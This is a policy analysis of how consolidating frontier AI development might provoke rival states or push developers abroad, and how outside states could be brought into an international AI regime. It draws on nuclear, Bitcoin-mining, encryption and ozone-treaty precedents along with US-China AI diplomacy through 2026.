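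Losing access to American knowledge probably made an independent British program harder to avoid, but it didn't create the program from nothing. It may also have slowed the program, because British scientists had to work out for themselves what the Americans could have told them. Exclusion can therefore add another dangerous project while also delaying it.

Prestige and distrust also mattered. In October 1946 two economic ministers argued that Britain couldn't afford £30–40 million for a plant to enrich uranium. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin won the argument by insisting on a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". Brown also quotes him as refusing to accept an American monopoly. Attlee left both economic ministers out of the meeting where ministers made the final decision.

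Congress allowed nuclear cooperation again in 1958. Britain kept making its own warheads, but in 1963 it agreed to buy American Polaris missiles and decided against developing an alternative. Renewed cooperation therefore prevented some duplication, but Britain had already built its own bomb.

China's bomb program has a similar history. The Soviet Union helped it until 1959 and then withdrew. China named its first bomb "596" after the year and month the Soviets refused further help, and tested it in 1964. As in Britain, the program had begun before the help ended.

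### Rivals that did not copy the leader

Germany had some of the world's best physicists in 1942 but decided not to try seriously for a bomb. When the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Germany is a poor test of whether one country's concentrated effort makes rivals speed up, because the Germans knew little about the Allied program. The Soviet Union from 1942 to mid-1945 is a better test, since its leaders knew about the program and still gave the bomb low priority.

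The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in 1983, shows that a frightened rival can respond without trying to match the leader. SDI aimed to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) examines official documents that show serious Soviet concern. According to Podvig (2013), the Soviet Union started several projects to build better missiles that could get past such a defense. But it also worked on its own space weapons, some of which it had begun before SDI.

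A government that feared an American AI project could likewise choose a response that takes fewer resources than a faster project of its own. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, China had already responded to American technology controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths. These restrictions hurt American companies but add no critical attempts.

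### How AI differs from the bomb

A government may be less able to provoke a rival in AI than the atomic cases suggest. Before the war, uranium's main use was to make a yellow pigment, and only a government would pay for a bomb, usually because it feared another government. AI companies, however, already have customers, and J.P. Morgan's researchers estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. Chinese firms would go on competing for users even if Washington did nothing.

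Even where commercial demand drives AI development, one country's concentrated effort could still provoke a rival to speed up. Companies build what customers will pay for, which may not be the largest possible model. JPMorganChase describes China's strategy as getting cheap, good-enough AI into as many industries as possible, while the United States concentrates on the frontier. A frightened Chinese government could tell companies to focus less on customers and more on catching up.

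### China's policy before and after the 2022 controls

China's ambitions in AI and chips predate the chip controls of October 2022, the clearest case of China losing access to American technology. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. A 2015 industrial plan had already called for greater self-sufficiency in chips.

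Funding gives a rough measure of how much the controls added. China's main state-backed chip fund, known as the Big Fund, raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (around $47 billion) in 2024. The second round was about 1.5 times the first. At the same growth, the third would have been about 300 billion yuan, so the actual figure was roughly 15% above trend.

Three rounds are weak evidence of a trend. The second round came a few months after the United States restricted sales to Huawei, so the earlier growth may partly be a reaction to that restriction. The fund is also only one source of money, since local governments and Huawei have spent heavily too.

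The controls probably affected Chinese companies more than they affected the fund. When companies could buy Nvidia's chips freely, few had a reason to accept Huawei's worse software. By taking the better product off the market, the United States sent customers to Huawei. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* observed in early 2025 that American policymakers already assumed that controls speed up Chinese self-reliance, and implicitly accepted this drawback. But greater self-reliance in chips doesn't necessarily mean a faster critical attempt, because the companies lost access to better chips.

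### Manhattan Project talk and the Genesis Mission

A US congressional advisory commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like program for AGI in November 2024. Two months later, Chinese state investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to use the "new whole-nation system" for AI. The Communist Party uses this term for directing state, company and university resources toward a national goal.

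These dates are consistent with a reaction to the commission, but there were other likely causes. DeepSeek's success with R1 made AI a more attractive investment, and new American tariffs and chip restrictions gave China other reasons to rely on itself. The party had also used the phrase for years. Xi told the Politburo to emphasize applications, which doesn't sound much like an order to race to superintelligence.

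The Genesis Mission came too late to explain the main priorities of China's current five-year plan. The party's Central Committee adopted the plan's outline in October 2025, a month before President Trump signed the order creating the mission. The outline promised extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. JPMorganChase says the final plan makes self-reliance in chips and computing a priority and calls for AI throughout the economy. The Genesis Mission also left American companies competing with each other, so China's response to it would be weak evidence of how China would respond to a merger.

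China's leading developers were still competing in 2026, with Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek each building their own models. The government has been more active in directing how companies use chips, for example by telling them to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Control over chips could be a first step toward a single national project, since it would let Beijing decide who can train large models. But it could also simply be a way to help Huawei.

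### Whether will or chips hold China back

If China already wants to build frontier AI as fast as it can and lacks only chips, frightening its leaders won't speed it up much. Rhodium Group reports that DeepSeek has called limited access to chips a significant obstacle. China can't quickly remove that obstacle by spending more, because it can't buy the machines that print the most advanced chips.

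Relying too much on such shortages is risky, because a shortage of uranium slowed the Soviet bomb project considerably but did not stop it. According to the historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. In May 1945, physicists on a Soviet mission to Germany found 100 tons of uranium oxide, which saved about a year on the first Soviet reactor, but in August Soviet leaders still didn't know where they would get enough uranium for a bomb. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied.

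Uranium turned out to be fairly common once people had a reason to look for it, but advanced chips have to be manufactured. Still, state money lets Chinese factories keep making chips on older machines, even when many of the chips are faulty. According to press reports cited by Rhodium Group, the share of usable Huawei AI chips from one production line rose from 20% to 40% in about a year. That doubles the output of usable chips without any new machines, though such gains become harder as the share approaches 100%.

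American forecasters made a related mistake about the Soviet bomb. In September 1948 the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have one by mid-1953, which was almost four years too late. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave some of the longest estimates even though he had access to more of its secrets than anyone. Gordin thinks Groves judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal times and didn't allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else for the bomb. A government could underestimate China in the same way if it measures China's lag while Chinese companies are chasing customers.

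By the earlier rule of thumb, each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months. If a crash program raised China's total supply of computing by a quarter, its developers would gain only about one month. If the government instead gave one project four times as much computing as any Chinese developer has now, that project would gain six or seven months, roughly the whole current lag.

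Pooling China's AI chips would be difficult. They are in different buildings, come from different makers and already serve customers. Rival teams would have to work together, and the government might manage them badly. But pooling wouldn't require any new chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's AI computing power, the total was about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. In 100 days, half of that could in principle do seven times the computing used to train Grok 4. These estimates are very rough.

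Chips therefore limit China's total AI development, but the share that goes to the frontier depends partly on political will. Provocation could have its largest effect by changing that share.

If China responded by merging its own developers, the danger might fall. With one home attempt at 5% risk and three outside attempts at 8% each, the total risk was 26.0%. If the three outsiders became a single project with one attempt at 8%, the total would be 12.6%. The merged project's risk would have to exceed 22% to push the total above 26.0%. A merger in China therefore isn't automatically bad for the country that provoked it, though people who worry about haste may think a risk that high is plausible.

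Access to chips could let American allies react more strongly than China. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea can buy advanced American chips, so money and political will limit them more than export controls do. If a single American project stopped selling them its best models, they could start or expand their own projects without first building a chip industry.

### Telling a reaction from an existing plan

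Rival states sometimes speed up unprovoked. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own in the following years. If the United States had announced a crash program instead, historians might now blame that program for the Soviet expansion.

The table lists evidence that would help show whether China was reacting to an American merger.

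| Evidence | More likely a reaction | More likely an existing plan |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Emergency orders soon after the merger, outside the usual planning cycle | Measures that carry out earlier plans on schedule |
| Spending | A jump in frontier AI but not in other favored industries | Similar growth in AI, robotics and batteries |
| Use of chips | The government moves chips from customer services to one training project | Companies keep dividing chips according to demand |
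| Safety work | Several developers shorten tests soon after the merger | Testing continues to change at its earlier pace |
| Internal records | Officials give the American project as their reason | Officials mainly discuss growth and domestic needs |

Comparisons with other countries would help too. If India and France increased their efforts as much as China did, the cause might be progress in AI itself rather than fear of the United States. Allies that had just lost access to American models would be a poor comparison, since they would have their own reason to increase their efforts.

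Internal records would be the best evidence, but they may come too late. Stalin's order of August 1945 appeared in a Russian journal only in 1995. A government considering a merger could instead publish a forecast of China's progress beforehand and compare it with what happened. The forecast would need to name something measurable, such as the date of the first Chinese training run above 10^27 FLOP. In the 1940s many Americans agreed that the Soviet Union was five years from a bomb. Some kept giving the same estimate as the years passed, and few specified whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile.

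## Whether restrictions move firms, researchers and chips abroad or underground

A consolidation regime could lead to new outside attempts even if no rival government reacted. The owners and staff of a company the regime closed might rebuild it abroad or continue secretly at home. In the running example, the country would be worse off than before if three of the four closed developers restarted abroad and were as risky as the other outsiders.

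To move abroad, a developer needs people, money, chips and electricity there. Money crosses borders easily, although a government can forbid its citizens to invest. Customs officers can stop chips, and the host country has to supply the electricity. People are usually free to leave a democracy, but its government can forbid them to do certain work abroad.

In October 2022, a US rule on "US persons" forced American toolmakers to pull their service engineers out of China's advanced chip plants. Rhodium Group notes that foreign toolmakers had to withdraw only employees with US passports, so their other engineers stayed. Such a rule restricts a country's own experts but not foreigners with the same skills.

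### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners try to earn new coins by running specialized machines that make enormous numbers of guesses, at a speed called the hashrate. When China banned mining in June 2021, the global hashrate fell by 38% within the month, roughly China's share before the crackdown, according to Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021). The table shows how the shares changed, based on location data that groups of miners reported to the University of Cambridge.

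| | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | About 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

By December 2021 the world's hashrate had almost returned to its level before the ban, so the ban had little effect on total mining after six months.

The ban explains only part of the shift to America. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* shows that China's share was already falling before the ban. The American hashrate grew by two-thirds between January and June 2021. At that pace it would have reached about 53 billion billion guesses a second by January 2022, but it reached 71. On this rough estimate, the ban accounts for less than half of the American increase after June.

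China's own figures are harder to interpret. Its reported share rose from zero in August to 22% in September. According to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), miners are unlikely to have been able to find or build hidden sites on that scale in a month, and many had probably never stopped but had made their machines appear to be in other countries until the miners felt safer. The zero in the table is therefore probably wrong.

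A good mining machine of that time made about 100 trillion guesses a second and drew a little over three kilowatts. China's reported hashrate in September would have required about 300,000 of these machines, drawing around a gigawatt, enough to run a million H100s. If that figure is right, a powerful government missed or tolerated a large amount of banned computing. But each mining machine works alone, so miners could scatter them over many small sites, some with off-grid electricity. Beijing might also try much harder to stop an AI project it considered dangerous.

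Miners who moved abroad couldn't always stay there for long. After power shortages, Kazakhstan raised taxes on mining and began to crack down on unregistered miners. In Russia, where the central bank wanted a ban, the hashrate fell by about a third between August and January.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

In the 1990s, American companies needed government permission to export strong encryption, so they often sold weaker versions abroad. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong methods, and on average the foreign products were about as good as American ones.

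These counts don't show that the controls caused the growth, since demand was rising as the internet grew. The new survey took only three weeks, and some of the products it added may have existed earlier. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, paid for part of the work.

The cases of individual companies are better evidence that the controls helped foreign competitors. An American advisory committee, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, described how the German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years, Brokat had half of the European market.

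American companies moved some development abroad, mostly by hiring people who already lived there. Hoffman and colleagues name PGP, RSA and Sun as companies that bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad. RSA opened an Australian subsidiary and hired two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written a free version of the software that secures web connections. According to Tech Monitor, RSA's Jim Bidzos said moving production offshore was the only way to compete.

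The US Commerce Department approved RSA's plan because the Australian subsidiary would use no American technology or staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Bellovin's *RSA's Australian deal* (1999). The controls therefore kept RSA's American engineers and code out of the Australian product but didn't stop RSA from selling strong encryption abroad. Hoffman and colleagues write that this was "not a case of the technology slipping away", because other countries already had the expertise. The government announced simpler export rules in September 1999 and published them in January 2000, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

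### Why frontier AI is harder to move

| | Bitcoin mining | Encryption software | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Technicians, available in many countries | A few specialists, already in many countries | Hundreds of specialists, concentrated in a few places |
| Machines | Each works alone | Ordinary computers | Tens of thousands of linked chips, subject to export controls |
| Electricity | Can come from many small sites | Very little | About 100 megawatts for 100,000 H100s |

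An American company that wanted to leave with 100,000 H100s would have to ship about $3 billion worth of equipment, and the government could refuse an export license. Many AI companies also rent their chips from cloud companies, which would have their own reasons to obey the law. Copying RSA by setting up a foreign subsidiary without American staff or technology would be difficult too, because the subsidiary couldn't use its parent's weights or training methods, although it could start from a foreign open model.

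The AI Diffusion Framework, which the US government issued in January 2025, would have made such moves harder. According to Rhodium Group, it capped chip exports to most countries and required the largest American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

Frontier AI development could become easier to move as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given ability. A developer would also need fewer people if AI systems did more of the research. And if a host country already had enough chips, the developer wouldn't have to bring any.

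### Possible host countries

The Gulf states have the largest plans. A May 2025 agreement provides for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and lets the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, a year's supply could repeat Grok 4's training run in about a month. Saudi Arabia made deals involving more than $80 billion of AI investment in both directions.

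These plans don't make the Gulf a refuge from American law. Press reports in 2025 said that about a fifth of the Emirati chips would go to the local company G42 and most of the rest to American companies. The United States could also stop further chip shipments to a country that took in developers it had shut down. Egan still worries that countries with plenty of money and energy could overtake the United States in computing if agreements lack safeguards. She wants to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies.

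She also suggests using Britain and Australia to get around American electricity shortages. That would put frontier data centers in countries where a purely American licensing law would have less force. A consortium that included both countries would avoid this problem.

Researchers could also join organizations that already operate abroad. France's Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025 and says it trained its Mistral Large 3 model on 3,000 Nvidia H200s. The United Arab Emirates has G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia has the state-backed company Humain. None of them had built a model that matched the best American ones by the end of 2025, but all could benefit from experienced staff. Google DeepMind in London is much stronger, but its American parent would be subject to an American regime.

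### Companies and researchers that have moved

The best-documented case in AI is Manus, a startup from China that makes AI agents. After an American venture capital firm led a $75 million investment in May 2025, Manus closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. The move let it avoid American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta announced that December that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion.

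In April 2026, Beijing ordered Meta and Manus to cancel Meta's US$2 billion purchase of the Singapore-based AI firm because it feared that other promising companies would leave, Lim reports in *Beijing blocks US$2 billion sale of Singapore-based Manus to Meta* (2026). During the investigation, China also barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By August, Manus was returning to operating independently, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

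According to Small's *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (2026), the decision alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to use the same route, known as "Singapore-washing". The Manus case shows that a company can leave because of a rule, and that its home country may still have power over it afterward. But it is a weak precedent for frontier training, because Manus built its product largely on other companies' models and so had no large training cluster to move. It was also avoiding investment rules rather than safety rules. Chinese developers that rent chips abroad do almost the reverse, moving their computing while their researchers stay at home.

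China has since tightened its controls on AI staff leaving the country. In May 2026 some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, learned that they needed approval to travel abroad. Exit rules in force since September 15 let officials block the departure of anyone who might endanger the country's industrial or technological security, according to 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026). Citing Bloomberg, 정's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (2026) reports that some executives' spouses and children now need approval too. The Straits Times points out that such rules may persuade ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important.

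A democracy would have trouble copying China's exit rules, but it can restrict what foreign researchers do. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to limit its most powerful models to US nationals, which shut out many of its own employees. In *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, Albergotti (2026) argues that applying the same limit to every lab could make frontier development unprofitable or even illegal, because all of them depend on foreign staff. An opinion piece in CounterPunch, *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* (2026), urged AI companies to leave the country in response, but there is no well-known case of a frontier company doing so.

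Established researchers don't seem to move readily. A Carnegie Endowment study followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers and found 87 still in the United States six years later, according to 24tv.ua's *Ведущие китайские инженеры в области ИИ больше не могут выезжать за границу*. That implies about 2% left each year.

Researchers who would otherwise stay might move abroad if they lost their funding. Foreign universities have recruited American scientists since the Trump administration disrupted research grants, and new physics PhDs left the country in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meet the researchers leaving the U.S. over Trump's funding cuts* (2026). Nobody has a reliable count of departures across all fields. AI rules didn't cause these departures, but a regime that closed four companies would also leave many researchers looking for work at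 once.

### MIRI's concern about a few researchers

MIRI argues that few people can advance frontier AI, so a country outside its proposed treaty could gain a lot if even a handful moved there. One precedent is the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. American officials kept him from leaving for five years, then let him go to China in 1955, where he led the development of its missiles. But Qian had a large state program behind him. AI researchers who moved to a country with few chips could test ideas and improve algorithms but couldn't train a frontier model. The concern is therefore most serious when the host country already has a lot of computing power.

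MIRI's plan would forbid its members' citizens to help with banned research anywhere, and people who crossed its red lines could be arrested even if they had moved to a non-member country. Governments would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from traveling to such countries, as the United States already does for employees of some research offices. They would also place auditors inside selected organizations, who could discover plans to move a team abroad.

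MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Western governments did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. A consolidating country could do this without a treaty, but it would have to compete with very high AI salaries. The threat of arrest would work less well for one country alone, because a host country that didn't share its fears might refuse to hand anyone over.

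### Documented moves and conjecture

Restrictions have moved Bitcoin machines abroad and underground, encouraged software companies to hire abroad, and led at least one AI startup to change countries. It is still conjecture that a frontier developer would rebuild its training operation abroad or in secret after being shut down. No country has shut one down yet, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about what would happen.

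It seems more likely that some of the staff would join outside developers that already have chips. This would speed those developers up without adding new projects, and it could either raise or lower the total risk. In the running example, the total risk after consolidation is 26.0%. It would fall to 21.1% if the newcomers brought better safety methods and cut each outsider's risk from 8% to 6%, but rise to 30.7% if they mainly helped the outsiders move faster and each one's risk rose to 10%.

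## What could bring outside states into a regime

A developer that moves abroad needs a host government that will let it work, so each state that joins a regime removes a possible refuge. The state also can't be an outside developer once it joins. Sanctions and threats of sabotage might push some states to join, but others will compare what the regime offers with what they could get by building AI alone.

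### The decision to join

A state has a reason to join if

access + security + share > expected value of building alone − penalties.

Access is the use of other countries' AI that the state would lose by staying out. Security is protection against attack, including attack with AI. The share is the money and influence that the regime gives its members. The expected value of building alone is the chance of success times the value of success, minus the cost of trying. The table applies this to two states, with invented numbers.

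| | Middle power | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success alone | 5% | 40% |
| Value of success | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of trying | 30 | 100 |
| Expected value of building alone | 20 | 300 |
| Penalties for building | 10 | 50 |
| What the offer has to beat | 10 | 250 |
| Access + security + share | 20 + 10 + 5 = 35 | 10 + 5 + 25 = 40 |

The middle power joins easily. China stays out, even though it is offered slightly more, because it would be giving up a project that might well succeed. It also gains less from access and security, since it already has good models and nuclear weapons. To bring China in, the regime would have to offer it more than six times as much.

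Fear of domination widens the gap. The leading country might use superintelligence against other countries whether or not they had joined. A middle power can do little about this, so joining hardly changes its risk, but China might be able to protect itself with its own project. If giving up that project raised China's chance of being dominated by 10 percentage points, and domination would be a loss of 1,000, the offer would have to be worth more than 350.

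Fear of losing control of AI, by contrast, makes joining more attractive. Suppose China's leaders thought that their own attempt added a 5% chance of a catastrophe, and they valued that catastrophe at −5,000. Building alone would then be worth only 50 to them, the penalties would cancel that, and (leaving domination aside) the offer of 40 would be enough. Convincing evidence of danger might therefore do more than any realistic amount of money or chips. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on awareness of the danger to bring countries into the MIRI treaty. They expect most countries to sign once they understand the risks, and mention security and access to AI infrastructure as extra encouragement.

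An inducement counts only if the state would lose it by staying out. If the middle power is already an American ally and can buy American models, the regime adds only the share of 5, which is less than the 10 it must exceed.

A state that has joined can also leave, so it faces the decision repeatedly. If better algorithms raised the middle power's chance of success from 5% to 10%, building alone would be worth 60 after penalties, and the offer of 35 would no longer be enough to keep it in the regime.

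### Chips for Peace

Benefit sharing means giving other countries part of what advanced AI produces. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish between sharing resources such as chips, giving access to AI systems, and passing on some of the profits. The motives they discuss include economic growth, technological independence and the giver's geopolitical aims. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), they also suggest sharing could appeal to leading states that want more of the world market.

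A state that shares AI to win customers may ask for nothing else in return. Sharing has to be part of a trade if it is to bring outside states into a regime. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that many international agreements work this way, such as the Nagoya Protocol, which can crudely be seen as payment for access to genetic resources.

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes such a trade for AI. Members would make three commitments:

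- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
- The countries that gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members.
- All members would help keep dangerous models, and the chips to build them, away from states that stayed outside.

The benefits would make up for the burden of the other two commitments. Members would write the agreed standards into their own laws, and other members and experts from an international body would inspect how well they had done it. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose its supply of chips and models. This is closer to licensing than to a merger, since each member could keep several developers.

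O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, warns that if the benefits for joining are badly designed, a country could collect chips and model weights and then leave the regime. He doesn't say which benefits would be safe to offer, but some are safer than others.

### Which inducements help a state build alone

A country that uses a model over the internet loses it when the supplier cuts off access, although it might have distilled part of the model's ability by then. If the country had received the weights, it would keep the whole model.

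Chips are a harder case because those reserved for running models on a country's behalf, as O'Keefe suggests, can usually train models too. If the country had 100,000 H100s on its own territory, it could leave the regime and repeat Grok 4's training run in about five months. Members could keep the chips elsewhere, but the country would then depend on whoever held them, which is a poor offer to a government that wants technological independence. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible international body that would acquire or develop AI and give countries access to it. A government might find it easier to depend on such a body than on a single foreign government.

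Offering countries money to join is fairly safe if export controls work, because a country that later left would have trouble buying enough chips with it, though it could still hire researchers. Yearly payments are better than a lump sum, since a country that leaves gives up the remaining ones. Forethought's international project, which would pay its investors a return, has this advantage.

A vote in the regime appeals to countries that would otherwise have no say. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint project that would give states sidelined by the race some influence over how AI develops. Working in the project, unlike voting, might help a country build a model. MAGIC would recruit experts from many countries and screen them for security risks. If one of those countries left, its researchers could take home knowledge that the other members would be unable to recover.

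Security guarantees could bring a state into a regime without giving it the means to build AI, but only if the state believes them. South Korea gave up a nuclear weapons program in the 1970s under pressure from the United States, its main protector. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014. In an AI regime, the country giving the guarantee would often be the one whose AI the other countries feared most.

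Help with safety is probably the least risky inducement to offer. Learning how to test models for dangerous abilities, or how to protect weights from theft, would do little to help a country build more powerful models. But some safety methods also make models more useful. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and the method then helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

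O'Keefe thinks the countries receiving benefits should help design the offer from the start. Similar programs at the International Atomic Energy Agency disappointed many poorer countries, and China may offer them technology with fewer conditions.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to a UN commission that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic work. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was operating, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. That December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never put into effect.

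The plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up developing its own bomb while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to make these concessions before receiving anything in return from a rival it didn't trust. An American offer to China could fail for the same reason if China had to stop before the United States had limited its own developers. But Stalin had already made the bomb a priority when the plan was proposed, so a better order of steps might not have changed his mind.

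The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made a more successful offer. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognized their right to civilian nuclear energy and promised them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. About 190 states have joined, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The exchange of technology explains only part of this success, since many members never wanted a bomb and others had American protection.

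India's nuclear program shows how peaceful technology can help a country build a weapon. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium made in the reactor for a nuclear test in 1974, which it described as a peaceful explosion. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and received the reactor years before the treaty existed, so this was not a failure of Article IV, though it is often cited as one. The suppliers relied on a promise about equipment that could serve both peaceful and military purposes, and a similar promise about AI chips would have the same weakness.

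North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, partly because the Soviet Union had promised it power reactors, which never arrived. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. Two years later it agreed to freeze its plutonium program in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. That deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

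The treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice and doesn't clearly require it to return what it received. An AI regime could require a departing member to hand back or disable its chips, but the other members would have to enforce that requirement against a country that had just rejected their rules.

O'Keefe points out that chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. Withholding them therefore hurts a country more, which strengthens the threat of expulsion. These uses also make chips harder to restrict, because many companies and hospitals have good reasons to want them.

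### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India stayed out at first, largely because they would have had to pay for more expensive substitutes. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The treaty also stopped members from trading the restricted chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which gave those countries another reason to join besides the fund. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The fund mostly paid for particular projects, such as converting a factory to a substitute, so a country that took the money didn't gain a better way to make the banned chemicals.

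*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a similar use of trade in AI. An international body would certify states that met its standards, and to be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. These restrictions would seriously hurt a small country that sells AI abroad. They would hurt China less, because China has a huge home market and its companies give many of their models away. An import ban can't easily stop people from downloading them.

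The ozone treaty also had an easier task because chemical companies could sell substitutes that did much the same job, while a country that gives up frontier AI has to use a weaker product or rely on someone else's. Cheating also left traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese government took action. A secret training run doesn't release anything that distant instruments could measure in this way.

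### American and Chinese offers

The United States already offers AI technology to other countries through an export program that began with an executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies propose packages that can include chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government can help buyers with loans. One aim is to stop countries from depending on Chinese technology.

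Such sales could still reduce the number of outside attempts. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) recommends giving countries useful AI applications so that they have less reason to want their own frontier computing power. This is plausible for a country that mainly wants better hospitals or schools, but less so for one that wants independence from the United States. Packages that include many chips would also make independent training easier.

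The Biden administration had planned to attach more conditions. Its AI Diffusion Framework divided the world into three groups and covered the storage of advanced model weights as well as chip sales (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies faced almost no restrictions, and countries in the middle group could raise their chip limits by agreeing to American security and export standards. The framework could have started a bargain like O'Keefe's if the Trump administration had kept it.

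Pax Silica, a group the State Department launched in December 2025, tries to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. Israel and Qatar, which have no formal diplomatic relations, both joined in January 2026. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) treats this as evidence that AI can achieve what decades of diplomacy couldn't. Their joining does show that access to the supply chain is attractive, but it is weak evidence about what a country would accept in exchange for restraint, because neither had to stop a frontier AI project to join.

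China makes its own offers. In 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for respect for national sovereignty and more help for developing countries. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Poorer countries would have more votes in the UN than they do in an American-led group, but China could still veto any binding Security Council action.

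China is also approaching American allies. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that China and Australia agreed in November 2026 to start a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications. A middle power with offers from both sides can refuse conditions it might otherwise accept.

### The US-China dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to begin talks on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the time that the two countries would set up a protocol, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

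China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month the two presidents agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November, while the White House said "by November", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

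There is no clear public confirmation that that round took place, and no published result. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for November 27. On November 24, an article in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as upcoming.

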